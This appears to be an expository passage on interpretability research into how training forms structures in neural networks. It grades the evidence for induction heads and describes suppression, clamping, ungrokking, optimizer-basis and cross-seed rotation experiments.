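| Claim | Status | Conditions | Still heuristic or open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines can add modulo $p$ | proved | exact cosine weights | whether a given network does it this way |
| Each neuron has one frequency and a doubled phase | observed | ReLU, AdamW, $p=23$, 512 neurons | how generally it holds |
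| The neurons together favour the right answer | proved | squaring neurons, every frequency equally common, balanced phases, equal strengths | how close a ReLU network comes |
| Fourier features give the largest margin | proved | $\ell_{2,3}$ penalty | whether training reaches them |
| Sums over neurons tend to the right values | heuristic, later made rigorous under a symmetry constraint | modified squared loss, infinitely many neurons | networks of ordinary width |
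| Stronger frequencies come first | proved in part | squaring neurons, tiny weights, neurons becoming active in groups | that the algorithm matches gradient flow |
| Single frequencies are the only local maxima | proved | squaring neurons of fixed length, odd modulus, all pairs | which one a neuron reaches |
| Phases align early | proved for simplified equations | squaring neurons, tiny weights, one frequency each | ReLU and AdamW |
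| The best-aligned frequency wins | proved for simplified equations | as above, but all frequencies at equal magnitude | unequal magnitudes, ordinary starting weights |
| ReLU roughly preserves one frequency | gradient calculated at one point | $p\to\infty$, pattern already present | the rest of training |
| Grokking has three stages | measured, with some of Tian's steps proved | 75% of pairs and strong weight decay, or 40% and weak | what causes each transition |

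## Experimental tests of claims about training

No complete theorem about training exists even for modular addition, so nearly every claim about why training produced a structure in a language model rests on experiments. Ablating part of a trained network shows at most what the network uses now. To learn whether a structure was necessary for training, or what made it form, researchers have to change the training or predict the outcome of a run nobody has tried.

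### Grading the evidence on induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than one layer, this drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A drop of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period.

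They graded six arguments separately for three groups of models. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Making the heads easier to form shifts the ability too | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
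| Ablating the heads reduces the ability | strong, causal | medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility |
| The known mechanism ought to help | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | analogy |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Each column's overall grade is the grade of its strongest argument. For the weaker claim that induction heads contribute something, the grade rises to "strong, causal" for small models with MLPs, and large models gain some mechanistic support. The study covered 34 models and more than 50,000 ablations, none of them on the full-scale models.

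The second argument comes from an experiment on training. A one-layer model can't normally form induction heads, because they rely on a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could match against a mixture of a token and the one before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The paper raises the concern that the sudden change might instead mark the point at which models learn to chain heads together in general. The experiment helps address this confound, because the one-layer models developed in-context learning without being able to chain heads. Other mechanisms could still matter in large models.

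Later work supports the narrow claim about copying better than the broad one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the attention-only model for the causal evidence. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance.

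*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports less consistent results for small open models. Ablating the single strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP in the same layer did as much damage or more.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe a different kind of head, which copies whole words or concepts. When the researchers ablated the ordinary token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, and finds little overlap between these and induction heads. The disagreement may be partly over definitions, since Olsson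 and colleagues measured falling loss across a text and did not focus on learning a task from examples. Still, the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models looks weaker now than in 2022.

### Suppressing a structure while the network learns

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its heads come to attend to a word's grammatical neighbours, for instance from a verb to its object. In ordinary training, this pattern appears suddenly, and soon afterwards the model gets better at grammar. To test whether the first change is needed for the second, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, added a term to the training loss:

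$$L=L_{\text{words}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\gamma(x_i,x_j).$$

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between the two. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the pattern and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three random seeds were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | General language tasks | Grammar test |
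|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row supports the premise that the training signal rewards the structure, because networks prevented from forming it ended up worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but this is too strong for grammar as a whole. The suppressed networks scored 0.67 on a test of choosing the acceptable sentence from a pair, where guessing would score 0.5. Chen and colleagues accept that these networks eventually developed other ways to represent some of what they had lost. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to these words for any reason, so some of the damage may come from missing information about nearby words.

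Rewarding the pattern didn't improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse. A structure can therefore be useful even when strengthening it doesn't help. Briefly suppressing the pattern gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, though this advantage stopped being significant in longer runs.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether gradients lead to the structure. Suppressed networks adopted a different strategy at around 6,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty well before then, the usual pattern still appeared, but after prolonged suppression it never rose suddenly. The structure was as useful as before, but the network had moved to weights from which training no longer found it, a change that ablating heads in a finished BERT could not have revealed.

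Researchers can also suppress a structure through the data. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) excludes tokens from the loss if induction could predict them, so training does not reward the model for copying them. Its models have 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, far more than BERT.

Another option is to give a model an easier way to do a task and see whether training still builds the usual structure. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gives models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in head for copying from the context. In a test on repeated random tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models but had only 4 induction heads, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15. The usefulness of copying therefore doesn't determine how many induction heads a model will form.

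### Holding part of a circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, wanted to know why induction heads appear so suddenly. Their starting point was a toy model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right value. In its simplest form the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-abc)^2.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.01, the gradient for $a$ is about 0.0001, and all three barely change for a long time. With $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, the gradient for $a$ is about 1, and $a$ approaches its final value smoothly. A sudden drop in the loss can come from parts that would each learn smoothly if the others were already in place.

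To look for such parts, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of two labelled images and a third image to label. They assigned the labels at random in each sequence, so the network had to look up the answer in the context. It first got stuck at 50% accuracy, choosing between the two labels, and then improved to 99.99%. In further runs, they used a method they call clamping, in which they replaced some of the activations with ideal values from the first step onwards and let the network learn the rest.

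| Held at ideal values throughout | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer's work and the copying | almost smoothly |
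| Everything except the copying | smoothly |

They conclude that three parts interact: one in the first layer that passes information forward, and two in the second layer, which find the match and copy the label. Earlier accounts had mostly taken the copying for granted. The division also explained differences in timing. Only matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of image, and only copying did when there were more labels.

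The same study shows how ablation can mislead. Removing any one of the eight second-layer heads except the strongest made almost no difference. Removing the strongest left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one working head in the second layer, each of the eight heads learned the task, though more slowly. The task therefore explains why the network has an induction head but not why any particular head became one.

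Clamping tests whether gradients reach a structure, and how quickly. Researchers must know the ideal activations beforehand, so they can only use clamping to examine a circuit they already understand. Nobody has shown that the same three parts explain the sudden change in a language model trained on ordinary text.

### Predicting ungrokking

An explanation gains more support from a surprising prediction than from fitting a known curve. Varma and colleagues propose that, in grokking, memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas generalising does not. There should then be a critical training set size below which memorising needs smaller weights than generalising. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its general solution if it was trained further on fewer examples than this, an effect they called "ungrokking".

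Their theory also predicted that the final test accuracy should change abruptly as the size of the reduced set passes near the critical size, and that it should not depend on the strength of weight decay. Their simplified simulation explains the second prediction, because changing the strength there alters the total output of the two circuits at the lowest loss but not the best ratio between them.

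Varma et al. (2023) trained small transformers on all the input pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued training them on only a subset. As the subset size decreased, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero over a narrow range, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. They also found this loss of accuracy, called ungrokking, on other tasks. Networks often forget one task when they train on another, but here the only change was to remove examples.

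This is good evidence for two of the theory's premises: the reward for the general solution depends on the amount of data, and a network loses that solution when the reward disappears, even if gradient descent has already found it. The drop alone would also fit other theories on which small datasets favour memorising, so the result about weight decay is stronger evidence.

A further, less risky prediction was that near the critical size, the two circuits might balance and leave the network with intermediate test accuracy, or one might dominate. Because the theory allowed either outcome, failing to find intermediate runs would hardly have counted against it. Of 200 runs trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate accuracy, one of them at 83%. None of these tests covers grokking without weight decay.

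### Changing the suspected cause

Large trained transformers have a few residual stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other, even though the architecture favours no particular axes there. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why, using a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values.

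They measured the effect by kurtosis, which is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are extreme. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell almost exactly to 3 when they rotated the activations at random. They then tested the possible causes:

- Layer normalisation treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. With a version that treats all directions alike, the extreme values remained.
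- Computers round numbers coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. It learned just as well, which it probably would not have done if rounding made certain axes useful. The extreme values disappeared from the residual stream but remained along the axes that the layers used.
- With a different rotation at each point where a layer reads or writes, the effect almost vanished, which suggests that the layers produce it together.

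Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimiser by elimination, but said they had not conclusively shown that it was responsible. Adam's path depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient is $(3,4)$. Ordinary gradient descent moves along that direction whatever the axes, but Adam's first step is along $(1,1)$, because it divides each component by its own size. If one first rotates the axes so that the gradient becomes $(5,0)$, Adam moves along $(1,0)$, which is the direction of $(3,4)$ in the original axes.

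In the LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

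The result for gradient descent is close to a theorem, because gradient descent cannot introduce a preference for particular axes if neither the loss nor the random starting weights favour any. The experiment confirms that nothing else in this setup introduced one. Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive, which is reasonable for their small model, but they leave open how Adam creates the extreme values. The symmetry argument was correct about the architecture, but to apply to trained models it needed the missing premise that the optimiser also preserves the symmetry.

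### Thresholds fixed in advance

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann, an independent researcher, set four numerical thresholds before analysing a 104,448-parameter transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann tested an explanation of one network first on that network, then on four others trained from different seeds.

| Measure | Threshold | Same network | Other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
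| Difference in output probabilities | below 0.0001 | 0.00017 | 0.00002 to 0.00019 |
| Difference in weights, after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patch effects | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

On the same network, the account narrowly failed the first test and passed the other three. McCann points out that those passes are no evidence for the account, because they were guaranteed. The account consisted of the trained weights with labels attached, so the difference in weights had to be zero. The method of predicting patch and ablation effects mathematically has to give the measured values, apart from small numerical errors.

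The original plan was more demanding. It called for a separately written algorithm and a different prediction method, whose predictions turned out to have correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 with the measured effects. McCann replaced both and cut the number of test samples from 100 million to 10 million, yet the paper calls a change to the regularisation its one deviation from the plan. Fixing the threshold in advance did little good because McCann could still change what it applied to.

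The thresholds were more useful across seeds, where the account clearly failed to carry over. McCann then proposed that the networks compute the same function but with their activations rotated relative to one another. Because this idea came from the failures, McCann tested it on new data, using nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. By the usual comparison of directions, at least 99% of the sparse autoencoder features in the middle layers matched between models. Yet an autoencoder trained on one model often reconstructed another's activations worse than guessing their average would. After a single rotation for each pair of models and layer, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variation.

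This tests the premise about measurement, and the usual measure did badly. The features had looked interchangeable by that measure, but an autoencoder couldn't use them without a correction. One person did this small study, and nobody has yet shown that a rotation is enough for much larger models.

### Public checkpoints and closed models

McCann also compared two public checkpoints from one Pythia-70M run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. In the one layer tested, an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint explained 91% of the variation in that checkpoint's activations, but did worse than guessing the average on the other. Rotating the activations raised the variation explained on the other checkpoint to 73%. This is only one pair of checkpoints, but it suggests a problem with Saphra's proposal to repeat analyses on earlier versions of a model. A feature may seem to be missing from an early checkpoint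 only because its direction has since changed.

Outsiders can make such comparisons because EleutherAI, which trained the Pythia models, published their checkpoints, the weights saved during training. When a company offers a model only through a chat window or a programming interface, outsiders can't ablate a head. If the company releases the final weights, they can, but they still need checkpoints to find out whether a structure formed before or after an ability.

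Most of the experiments here penalise a structure, clamp part of a circuit or change the optimiser, so researchers have to train the network again. That takes the training data, code and settings, as well as enough computing power. Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times for each setting, but few organisations could do the same with a leading language model. Even access to a company's own models doesn't guarantee strong evidence. Olsson and colleagues worked at Anthropic, but had only about 15 points in training to compare for their large models.
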